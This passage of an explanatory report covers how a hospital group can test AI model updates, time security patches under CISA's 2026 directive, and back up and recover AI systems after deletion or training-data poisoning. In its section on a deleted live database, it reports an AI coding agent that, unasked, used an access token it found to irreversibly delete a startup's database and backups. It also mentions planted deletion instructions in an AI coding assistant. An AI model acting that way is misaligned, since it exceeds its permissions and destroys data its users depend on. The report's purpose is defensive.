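4. Pull out the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and show them to the radiologists.
5. Check that the model's probabilities are still calibrated, and reset the threshold for escalating a scan if they have shifted.
6. Repeat the security tests, with new attacks as well as the old ones, and confirm that the system has gained no extra permissions.
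7. Have experienced users try the new version, and let a well-founded objection stop the release.
8. Run the new version in the background on live scans without showing its output, then introduce it at one site, with the old version ready to restore.

The test set has to be large. If a model misses 10% of urgent scans on average, it could miss anywhere from about four to 16 in a set of 100 by chance, so the group could easily overlook a rise to 15%. With the 2,000 urgent scans from a full year, the range is roughly 174 to 226 misses, and a rise to 15% would produce about 300.

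A security patch that doesn't change the model needs much less testing. If the group updates PyTorch but keeps the same model file, the same scans should produce the same flags, apart from tiny rounding differences. Staff can run a few hundred stored scans before and after the patch and compare the outputs automatically. If the flags differ, the patch has changed how the system prepares or processes scans, and the group should treat it as a new version. If they match, the group can install the patch without first completing the longer list.

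## How soon should a security update be installed?

After confirming that a patch leaves its scan model's flags unchanged, the hospital group still has to decide when to install it. Waiting gives attackers more time to use the flaw, but if staff install a faulty patch everywhere at once, every machine fails together. The sensible delay is hours for a few flaws and weeks or longer for most.

### How attackers use a patch

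Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old and new versions of the program, find the lines that changed and work out what the old lines allowed. They then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and scan the internet for machines still running the old version. Sometimes attackers use a flaw before any patch exists, which is called a zero-day attack.

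The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use was one day in 2026, according to the industry tracker cited in The Cipher Brief. A press release from the US telecoms company Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes AI as accelerating attacks "from months to hours".

These figures cover only the flaws that attackers use. Carpenter (2026), in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*, puts that share at about 1% of publicly numbered flaws, lower than the 5% that Woods and Seymour gave. An average of one day also need not mean that attacks typically start after a day. If a tracker counts zero-days as negative numbers, and half the flaws are attacked 10 days before disclosure and half 12 days after it, the average is one day. So a hospital shouldn't expect every flaw to be attacked within a day, but when a patch comes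 out, it often can't tell whether attackers will use that flaw.

### How long organisations take

The most quoted figure for how long organisations take to resolve a vulnerability fully is a median of 43 days, from Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that this rose from 32 days a year earlier, and that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the number of organisations as 13,000. CISA officials used the 43-day figure to explain why they were changing the federal deadlines, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* mistakenly calls the figure a mean.

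Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a much shorter median of nine days from detecting a known exploited flaw to closing it. His employer, Qualys, scans customers' machines for flaws and supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. The two medians probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while full resolution means fixing the flaw everywhere in the organisation. A hospital that patched 60 of its 100 affected servers within nine days and the last one on day 43 would fit both. An attacker may need only that last server, so the longer figure is the better guide to how long the hospital stays exposed.

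Organisations seem to be falling behind because they have more flaws to patch. Verizon found that the median organisation had 50% more critical vulnerabilities to patch than the year before. Abbasi counted 527 million cases of a known exploited flaw on a machine in 2025, up from 296 million in 2024. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of these cases were still open, compared with 27% a year earlier. Some of the increase may be due to Qualys scanning more machines, an effect Abbasi doesn't separate out.

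According to runZero's *Beyond bugs*, Verizon's analysts wrote that even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of these cases in the first week after detection, and suggested that this might be a "speed of light" for patching. Abbasi goes further, arguing that no extra spending on staff, tools or procedures can close the gap, so repair has to become automatic. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the evidence for it is weak. An organisation that cannot fix all the listed flaws quickly may still be able to fix the five worst. Verizon's analysts themselves concluded that organisations need to fix the right flaws first.

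Faster patching would also leave most breaches unaffected. Exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way in, ahead of phishing and stolen passwords, but attackers did so in only 31% of the breaches that Verizon studied, and in 20% of those in healthcare.

### What AI has changed in 2026

AI tools can search code for flaws much faster than people can. Two CISA officials, Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, wrote that AI is "vastly increasing the pace" of discovery, CyberScoop reports. The Center for Internet Security says the volume of reports has overwhelmed the people who handle them. It says this is why cURL, a widely used file-transfer tool, and the HackerOne IBB, which paid researchers for finding flaws in shared software, closed their programmes.

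Finding more flaws helps defenders if they fix them before attackers know of them. But each time a fix is released, users have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, and a hospital's IT department has no more people to install patches than it had last year. The tools that find flaws also help attackers compare the program before and after the fix and write an exploit, which can leave less time to install each patch.

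It is harder to say how much of the recent change is due to AI. Verizon's data end in November 2025, and Help Net Security notes that they predate the surge in AI-assisted research. So AI can't be the main reason the median rose to 43 days. The attackers Verizon studied used AI, but mostly for familiar methods. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Carpenter says that the number of flaws had been growing, and the time to exploit them shrinking, for decades before tools such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared.

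### The new federal deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first and lets them defer many of the rest. An earlier directive had set one deadline for most flaws in the KEV, typically two weeks. Agencies must now answer four questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that outsiders can reach it over the internet or another public network?
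- Is the flaw in the KEV?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

The full text, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, counts reliable theft of login details as total control and knocking a service offline as partial. It leaves the agency to answer only the question about exposure, because CISA publishes the other answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

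| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the KEV, exposed | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check | 14 days |
| In the KEV, not exposed | 3 days and check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in the KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in the KEV, not exposed | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

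"Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

Under the table, an agency has three days to install the update whenever at least three of the four answers are the dangerous ones. In those cases, it must also check for a break-in if the flaw is in the KEV and gives an attacker total control.

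Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* describes the strictest category as flaws that meet all four criteria. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by Tenable, which sells scanning software, instead makes the category too broad by applying the three-day deadline and a check to any KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control. Two examples from a federal hospital show why the difference matters.

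The hospital runs a chatbot for referrals on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. A researcher reports a flaw in the chatbot's software that attackers could exploit automatically to gain total control. Nobody has seen an attack, so the flaw isn't in the KEV. The hospital still has only three days to install the update, though it doesn't have to check for a break-in. An administrator who thought all four criteria had to apply might have delayed the update for weeks.

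If the hospital disconnects the server from the internet, the limit rises from three days to 60. If CISA then adds the flaw to the KEV, the limit falls back to three days and a check is also required, even though the server is still disconnected. A known exploited flaw like the one in Langflow would get the same three-day limit on an internal server if CISA rated it as automatable and as giving an attacker total control.

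In the other example, the operating system on the hospital's scan server has a flaw that lets someone who is already logged in take full control. Attackers have used the flaw elsewhere, so it is in the KEV, but outsiders can't reach the server and nobody can automate the attack. By Tenable's account, the hospital would have three days to install the update and would have to check for a break-in, but the table gives it 14 days and requires no check. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, print the same 16 deadlines as CERT/CC, so Tenable's version looks like a plain error.

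CISA was already setting deadlines this way in August 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. It gave agencies three days to fix a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database, and two weeks to fix a 2015 flaw in a software component called libuser. The libuser flaw is useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine. The age of both flaws also shows why an organisation can't assume that an old unpatched flaw has become harmless.

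The emphasis on exposure comes from CISA's observation, reported by Paubox, that intruders already inside a network mostly use its ordinary tools and accounts and exploit few further flaws. This supports patching internet-facing machines first. The argument is weaker for a hospital where one stolen password opens most of the internal network, because an "unexposed" server there may be only one step away from the internet.

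### Checking for an earlier break-in

A patch stops new intruders from using a flaw but doesn't remove one who is already inside. The intruder may have created an account or copied passwords that will still work after the patch. Installing the patch can also destroy evidence of the intrusion if the computer has to restart, because restarting erases its memory.

CISA's guidance therefore sets the order of the steps, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises. Within two hours of a KEV listing, staff should work out which machines are affected and set up a communication channel that an intruder can't read. Over the rest of the first day, they should save the contents of memory, then patch and begin to isolate the affected systems. On the second day, they should look for signs of unauthorised access, stolen data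 or movement to other machines. They should finish a report by the end of the third day.

This is a lot of work for a small IT department, and a three-day deadline leaves no time to do it after the patching. To follow the guidance, a hospital would need to decide beforehand who will save the evidence from the scan server on a weekend, and have the tools ready.

### Can agencies manage three days?

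According to FedRAMP (2026), agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies and have until 7 December to begin meeting the full timelines. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, will give providers that miss the December date until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan before revoking their certification. The directive doesn't apply to private hospitals, national security systems, or certain military and intelligence systems, though CISA encourages everyone to adopt the approach.

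The strongest evidence that the plan is workable comes from CISA's analysis of one large agency. According to CyberScoop, Butera told reporters that only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tier and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If the agency had 200,000 open cases, it would have to fix 2,000 urgently and could postpone 120,000. The time saved by postponing is supposed to go towards the urgent fixes.

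Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA and now works for runZero, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. He also expects such deadlines to be frequent. This is consistent with the 1% figure, because a small share of all open flaws can still mean a new emergency every week, and each one interrupts other work.

Other practical problems support his doubt. The limits are in calendar days, so an agency that learns on Friday of a flaw with a three-day limit has until Monday. Carpenter says that large organisations often have a board that must approve changes to live systems, and a board that meets weekly can't approve a three-day patch in time unless it agrees a faster procedure in advance. Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of numbered flaws had the ratings from CISA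 that agencies need to use the table. Garrity's company sells such ratings, but Carpenter also says that coverage is incomplete. FedRAMP handles the gap by telling cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

Agencies may also face little pressure to meet the deadlines. Under the earlier directive, they had to report on their KEV flaws but faced no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. The new directive requires more reporting but still includes no penalty in the text that Red Sky Alliance reproduces. CISA must use data to reassess the timelines once a year, which should eventually show whether the three-day deadline was realistic.

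In October, attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on Tuesday 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to act. It was still unclear how widespread successful attacks were. The order shows that even before December, CISA is willing to set deadlines of a few days, but it does not show how many agencies met this one.

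### When the update does the damage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a crashed computer couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand.

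The file added new kinds of attack for CrowdStrike's software to look for, but did not patch the program itself. It made the software read a 21st value from a list that contained only 20. CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages but sent files of this kind to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to stay one version behind. An organisation with a careful update policy can therefore still run software that updates part of itself outside that policy.

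Attackers can also tamper with an update. In March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use language models from many companies, on the main public site for Python software. The altered versions collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed them. The attackers had obtained the developers' publishing credentials after compromising Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM project used. The site blocked the altered versions within hours, but an organisation whose systems installed every new release automatically could have had its keys stolen by then.

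In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, to which an outsider had added instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said an error in the added code kept the instructions from running, and replaced the version about a week after releasing it.

### Signatures, waiting periods and staged rollout

A digital signature lets a computer check who published an update and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and the computer verifies the signature with the matching public key. The computer can then reject a fake update that an attacker offers on another website, or a real one that an attacker has altered on its way to the customer.

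Checking signatures wouldn't have prevented any of the three incidents above. CrowdStrike's file was genuine, Amazon itself released the altered assistant, and the attackers published their version of LiteLLM through the project's own account. Organisations should still check signatures, because otherwise an attacker could supply a fake update without breaking into the publisher.

A waiting period protects better against this kind of tampering. An organisation fixes the exact version of each library it uses and refuses any newer one until it has been public for, say, three days. That would have kept out the tampered LiteLLM versions, but not the altered Amazon Q, which was available for longer. Waiting is useful even if most users do it, because security companies examine new packages as soon as they appear and can discover bad releases before those users install them.

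A fixed waiting period also delays urgent patches. A hospital that refuses every release less than a week old can't fix a flaw within three days. It needs an exception for named flaws, where someone must check that the new version is the developers' fix and approve only that version.

In a staged rollout, staff install an update on a few machines, watch them, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. If the hospital group has 2,000 computers, it could start with 20, move to 200 after a few hours and do the rest the next day. If the update crashes every machine, as CrowdStrike's did with nearly every Windows computer it reached, the group loses 20 computers instead of 2,000.

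Rarer faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes 1% of computers, a group of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including at least one that crashes, while a group of 200 has an 87% chance. The first 20 should therefore include every important type of machine, such as a scan server, a ward computer and a radiologist's workstation, instead of 20 similar machines in the IT office. If the hospital has two servers so that one can take over from the other, staff should never update both in the same stage.

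An update can be installed in stages within a three-day limit as long as nobody has to wait for a meeting between stages. Installation takes longer when the vendor of a medical device has to approve the patch first. In the meantime, staff can block outside access to the device or switch off the vulnerable function.

### What a day's delay costs

Whether to install a patch immediately or test it first depends on the expected loss from each choice. As an invented example, suppose the hospital group has an exposed server with a flaw that attackers are using widely, and the chance of an attack costing $5 million is 1% each day. A day's delay then costs $50,000 on average. If there is also a 0.5% chance that the patch is faulty and causes $2 million of damage, the expected loss from the patch is $10,000, a fifth of the expected cost of waiting one day.

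For a flaw on an internal server that attackers have shown no interest in, the daily chance might be 0.01%. A day's delay then costs $500, and it makes sense to wait for tests.

The two losses are not quite comparable, because delay costs more every day and the patch is a single risk. Tests also miss some faults. Waiting *d* days for a test is worthwhile if

*s* × *q* × *F* > *d* × *p* × *L*

Here *s* is the share of faulty updates that the test catches, *q* is the chance that the update is faulty, *F* is the damage a faulty update would cause, *p* is the daily chance of an attack and *L* is the loss from an attack. If the test catches 80% of faulty updates, it saves an average of $8,000, and the longest worthwhile wait depends on how likely an attack is.

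| Daily chance of an attack | Cost of one day's delay | Longest wait worth the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | About 4 hours |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | About a day and a half |
| 0.01% | $500 | 16 days |

Four hours is enough to try the patch on 20 machines but not to run a week of tests. If the group can cut the daily chance from 1% to 0.01% by taking the server off the internet, it has 16 days instead of four hours. CISA also gives agencies more time to fix some flaws if they take the same step. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that removing a machine from public exposure can move 76.7% of its flaws to a later deadline. However, any patients or other hospitals that use the server would lose access while it is disconnected.

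The daily chance of attack can also change during the wait. Suppose the group plans a three-day test of a patch for a flaw with a 0.01% daily chance of attack, but there is a 10% chance that someone publishes an exploit after the first day and raises the daily chance to 1%. If the group would finish the test anyway, the expected cost of waiting is $11,400, more than the $8,000 the test saves. If it would instead stop the test and install the patch within a day of the news, the expected cost falls to $6,400, so the test is worth starting.

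So a group that can react quickly has time to test more. But it has to learn of a flaw early, and a KEV listing comes too late. Abbasi found that the organisations with the best records estimate which flaws attackers are likely to use and start work on them days or sometimes weeks before the listing. Even so, in 2025 the organisations in his data patched only 12% of cases before CISA listed the flaw.

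The damage from a faulty patch depends on which machine fails. It may be about $2 million for the image archive and $100,000 for the server that only sorts the queue. But an intruder on the sorting server might still reach the archive, so the possible loss from an attack is $5 million for either machine. With a 0.1% daily chance of attack, it is worth delaying the patch for testing by a day and a half on the archive, but by only about two hours on the sorting server.

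## What has to be recoverable when an AI system fails?

Installing security updates promptly makes break-ins rarer, but the hospital group will still occasionally lose data to an intruder, a faulty update or human error, and it will then need a backup to restore. With ordinary software, staff restore the files and check that the programs run. An AI system can run normally after a restore and still give wrong answers, because its output depends on several parts that have to match each other.

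### What belongs in the copy

Megas and colleagues recommend protected, regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files. To run the chest-scan system again and find out what went wrong, the hospital group would need somewhat more:

- the current model file and earlier versions;
- the settings, such as the threshold for flagging a scan or a language model's standing instructions;
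- the exact versions of the libraries and of the programs that prepare the scans;
- the training scans with their diagnoses, and any reference data the system looks up;
- test scans with known diagnoses that the model has never trained on;
- a log of every output and what staff did about it;
- the keys that open the encrypted backups.

Suppose the newest version of the model gives lower scores than the previous one, so the group lowers the threshold for flagging a scan from 0.5 to 0.3. If staff later restore the new model with the old threshold, the system will flag fewer urgent scans without showing an error message. The group should therefore save all the parts of a working version under one version number and restore them together.

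Microsoft's guidance on assessing the security of machine-learning systems advises organisations to give every trained model a unique version number and keep a complete copy of its training data. It also advises withdrawing any model that can't be traced to its training data until it can be. Few hospitals could follow this advice for a model they bought. If the vendor runs the model online, the hospital can't copy it. The hospital can still keep its own settings, test scans and logs, and use the contract to require the vendor to keep the previous version available.

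Every extra copy is also something an intruder can steal. The NSA and its partners recommend immutable backups, which nobody can alter, but they also tell organisations to plan for the irretrievable deletion of models and keys after any process that exposes them. An organisation can largely do both by encrypting each copy and storing the key elsewhere. Destroying the key then makes the copy unreadable, even though the backup itself can't be altered.

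### How much can the group lose, and for how long?

The recovery point is how much recent data an organisation can accept losing, measured in time before the failure. The recovery time is how long a service may stay down. An organisation needs to choose both before it buys a backup system, because they determine how often it must copy its data and how fast it must be able to restore it.

The hospital group takes about 274 scans a day. If it copies the archive every night, a failure just before the next copy would lose a full day of scans, including five or six urgent ones. Hourly copies would cut the loss to about 11 scans. If the scanners keep their own images for a few days, staff can resend them to the archive, but radiologists would have to rewrite any lost reports.

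The group might set these targets, which are invented:

| What the group restores | Recovery point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent scans and reports | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Log of AI outputs and staff decisions | 5 minutes | 1 day |
| Model, settings and software | The last approved version | 3 days |
| Training data | 1 day | 1 month |

The model can stay down for three days because radiologists can read the scans in order of arrival. This assumes they clear the queue every day. If they have a week's backlog, an urgent scan could wait a week, so the group would need the system back within hours.

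The group also has to check that it can meet its targets. If the whole archive holds 200 terabytes and the group can copy back 500 megabytes a second, a full restore takes more than four and a half days. Scans from the last three months might fill only five terabytes, which would take just under three hours, so staff should restore those first. Staff also need time to notice the failure, shut out the intruder, rebuild the servers and test the result, so the group will miss its four-hour target if it plans only for the copying.

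### Keeping one copy out of reach

Some organisations continuously mirror their data to a second server. This protects them if a disk breaks, but the mirror also repeats any deletion or encryption within seconds. A separate copy, kept elsewhere under different passwords, survives if an intruder steals one administrator's account. An intruder can't reach an offline copy over the network, but that copy is only as recent as the last time somebody connected it. An immutable backup can stay connected and up to date, but it is protected from changes or deletion only for the period the organisation chose.

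Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is the newest large survey of how ransomware victims recover. Sophos, which sells security products, paid a research firm to question 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of the 1,214 whose data was encrypted, 66% restored data from backups (up from 54% a year earlier), 48% paid the ransom and got data back, and 2% recovered nothing.

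Organisations could give more than one answer, and judging by the figures, at least 16% both used backups and paid. Some may have paid to stop the attackers from publishing stolen files, but others probably had backups that covered only part of what they lost. The survey therefore can't show how often a backup alone was enough.

Of all the victims, 55% recovered within a week and 83% within a month. These figures include the 44% whose data the attackers never encrypted. If all of that group recovered within a week, only about a fifth of the organisations with encrypted data did. A hospital should therefore plan for the possibility of weeks without its archive.

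In Sophos's 2024 survey, 94% of ransomware victims said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. Attackers therefore reached the backups in slightly more than half of all attacks, close to the half that the hospital group considered in its budget. Only 26% of victims with compromised backups had fully recovered within a week, compared with 46% of the others. These answers are self-reported, and Sophos gains if readers worry about ransomware, but no better figures cover as many organisations.

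### Checking that a copy works

A matching digital fingerprint shows that a backup hasn't changed since staff made it, but not that it was good to begin with. For training data, the NSA and its partners also want organisations to sign the original data digitally and have each person who changes it sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, staff should stop the training and audit the whole database.

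NIST's data-integrity guides from 2020, written for ordinary computer systems, cover protecting data, detecting damage and recovering from it. They combine backups with secure storage, logs and tests for corruption, so that staff can identify the last good copy.

An organisation also has to practise a full restore. Suppose a system has 20 parts, and each has a 98% chance of restoring correctly. If their failures are independent, all 20 restore correctly only 67% of the time, so a group that tested one part at a time could pass nearly every test and still fail a third of its full restores. For the chest-scan system, staff should restore everything to an isolated machine, run the test scans, check that the flags match those from the day the group approved that version, and record how long the exercise takes.

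The makers of a Swedish television series did not learn that their backup had failed until they needed it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's claim that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the finished season. The broadcaster, TV4, blames human error and denies that an agent acted on its own. The team had to edit the season again from the raw footage, which had survived.

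### An AI agent that deleted a live database

A better-documented deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup that makes car rental software. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by Railway, the company that hosted the database, Abdelwahab explains that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume, or virtual disk, holding the live data with a single command. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours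 to reverse the deletion, but the agent's command took effect immediately.

PocketOS seemed to have lost its backups as well. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that Crane complained they were on the same volume as the live data, so one command removed both. His staff began rebuilding records by hand. Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the database but later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

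Recovery was possible because a copy survived the agent's command. Railway keeps its own "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups themselves. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable, and he doesn't specify which copy Railway restored.

PocketOS may also have been lucky. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same command and asked for help on Railway's support forum, where a Railway employee said the deletion was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). Railway may have looked harder for PocketOS's data because Crane's complaint had spread widely online. A hospital shouldn't rely on a supplier's private copy unless its contract guarantees access to it.

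Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including those of backups. This works well when somebody notices the mistake within two days, as PocketOS did, but it would not help with damage that takes months to notice.

### Why poisoning is harder to undo than deletion

After a deletion, staff usually know what they have lost, and the newest copy is the best one to restore. After poisoning, the newest copy may be the worst, and staff don't know how far back to go. A clean copy exists only if

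age of the oldest copy > time since the poisoning began

If a hospital group keeps backups for 30 days and an intruder started changing diagnoses 45 days ago, every backup contains false diagnoses. Immutable backups wouldn't help, because they would preserve the false diagnoses along with the true ones.

Keeping a few older copies costs less than keeping every daily copy for longer. Railway lets customers keep daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. If poisoning began 45 days ago, only a monthly copy could be clean, and the newest clean one would be between 45 and 75 days old. Restoring a 75-day-old copy of the hospital's records would leave out about 20,500 scans, which staff would have to check and add back from another source. If the poisoning began more than 89 days ago, no copy would be clean.

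Poisoned training data can stay hidden for much longer than that, because it does no harm until someone trains a model on it. Suppose an intruder changes diagnoses in January, the vendor retrains the model in December, and the hospital group notices the extra misses the following March. The group would need a copy of the data that is 14 months old. It should therefore keep a copy from before each round of data collection for as long as it uses a model trained on the data from that round. If the vendor retrains once a year, the group needs to keep only one extra copy a year.

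With a record of changes, staff may not need to restore an old copy of the data. The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only record, in which each change adds a new entry without replacing the old one. If an intruder used a stolen account to change 300 diagnoses, staff could list everything that account did and reverse those changes without losing 100,000 genuine records. But they couldn't use the record to detect data that was already false when it arrived.

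Staff may also have to work out when the damage began. If they have 32 weekly copies of a drug database and know that one dose is wrong, they can check a copy from the middle of the period, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five checks are enough to find the week when the dose changed. This method won't find wrong doses that nobody has noticed.

Megas and colleagues recommend testing restored models and training data for leftover poisoning, but only in their column on AI for cyber defence. For an organisation's other AI systems, they give the check a priority of 3 and write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. That seems too little for a hospital, because standard practice would check that the restored model matches the backup file, and a model that was poisoned before it was backed up would pass.

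### Retraining, and making a model forget

Megas and colleagues write that recovering from an attack on an AI system can mean restoring a backup, returning to an older version or, in the hardest cases, retraining the model completely. If the hospital group has a version from before the poisoning, it can return to it in hours, with somewhat lower accuracy. Otherwise, the vendor has to retrain the model on verified data.

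To verify a diagnosis, staff need a source that the intruder couldn't alter, such as a laboratory result in a separate system. Checking 100,000 diagnoses at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Checking a random sample of 600 is much quicker, and if 500 of the 100,000 diagnoses are false, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample can show that someone has poisoned the data, but staff still have to find the other false records, starting with those that the intruder could have changed.

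The group can rebuild its training data if the original scans and independent test results survive, much as the Swedish editors could recut their series from the raw footage. But a retrained model is a new version, so the group has to repeat all the checks it would run before any other update.

Because retraining is slow and expensive, researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model, a process called machine unlearning. Most methods adjust the model's weights to reverse what it learned from those records. Staff can use these methods only if they know which records are false. It is also hard to confirm that the influence is gone. The surest test is to compare the result with a model trained from the start without the false records, but this requires the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid.

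Developers can prepare to remove records from an AI system by splitting the training data into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove one patient's record, they retrain only the model that learned from it. This works less well for poisoning. If an intruder has altered 50 records scattered at random, each part has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one, so the developer will almost certainly have to retrain all ten models.

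### Finding and reopening past decisions

Repairing a model improves its later answers, but some patients will already have gone home because of a wrong one. Suppose the hospital group had let its AI close unflagged scans, and poisoning reduced the share of urgent scans it flagged from 90% to 60% for 45 days. Of the roughly 12,300 scans processed in that time, about 247 would have been urgent, and the AI would have closed 99 of those without anyone seeing them.

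If the group has logged which model version scored each scan, staff can run a clean version on the same scans and list those that only the clean version flags. If the poisoning didn't change the number of false alarms, the list would contain about 74 urgent scans, which a radiologist could read in under four hours. The clean version would also have missed the other 25 urgent scans through ordinary error. Without the log or a clean version, radiologists would have to read all 11,600 unflagged scans, which would take about 580 hours.

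The log should therefore include the input or a link to it, the score, the model version, the threshold and what staff decided. Megas and colleagues give priority 1 to recording which data version and settings went into a model, and priority 2 to backups. This order makes sense for critical decisions, because a group without records may never find the patients it harmed, which is worse than the time lost without a recent backup. The NSA and its partners recommend immutable storage for logs, which stops an intruder from hiding which decisions were affected.

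Decisions that people made after seeing a wrong score are harder to correct. Staff can recalculate a defendant's risk score, but not the sentence the judge would have given after seeing the new one. Someone who hasn't seen the old score should decide the case again. An agency with thousands of cases should start with people who are still being harmed, such as those in custody or patients who need treatment. In other cases, it can only offer repayment or compensation, as when the Australian government refunded debts it had raised under Robodebt.

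The group also has to correct these decisions before it retrains the model. If its records still list 99 urgent scans as healthy because the poisoned AI closed them, the group will train the next version on those errors.

### Working without the AI

Staff have to do the AI's work themselves until they trust the restored system. The hospital group needs a written procedure for this, with printed copies because a ransomware attack could encrypt the digital ones. For example, referring doctors could mark urgent requests by hand, and radiologists could read new scans on the scanner's own screen while the archive is down. The procedure should name who can switch the AI off and who decides that it is safe to use again.

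A written procedure is little use without enough people to follow it. If the AI only sorts the queue, the radiologists have the same number of scans to read when it fails. But if the group lets the AI close unflagged scans, an outage adds about 256 scans a day, which take nearly 13 hours to read, or 115 hours over nine days. A group that cut radiologists' posts when it bought the AI would need to hire temporary staff at short notice, and other hospitals might want the same people if the attack hit their shared vendor. The group should subtract the cost of standby staff from the savings it expects from the AI.

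Microsoft recommends repeated continuity tests for critical AI systems. The hospital group could hide the AI's flags from its radiologists for one day each quarter, sometimes on a weekend, and measure how long urgent scans wait. The AI could keep running in the background so that someone could check at the end of the day for urgent scans the radiologists had missed.

Staff may also have become worse at working without AI. The strongest evidence is a Polish colonoscopy study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI. The study compared 795 examinations before the change with 648 after it, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

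It is less certain that lost skill caused the fall. The study was observational, with no control group, and critics noted that the clinics had also become much busier. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of the same length, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of 734 examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it before AI was introduced. If lost skill were the only change, one would expect the AI to make up for more of it. A change in the patients or the workload probably explains part of the fall.

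Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff can work as well without AI as they did before it arrived. A few drill days a year won't reveal a decline of this size, because a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI was introduced and 820 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing radiologists takes far fewer cases. On drill days, the group can mix old scans with known diagnoses into the queue and count how many of the urgent ones radiologists find without AI.
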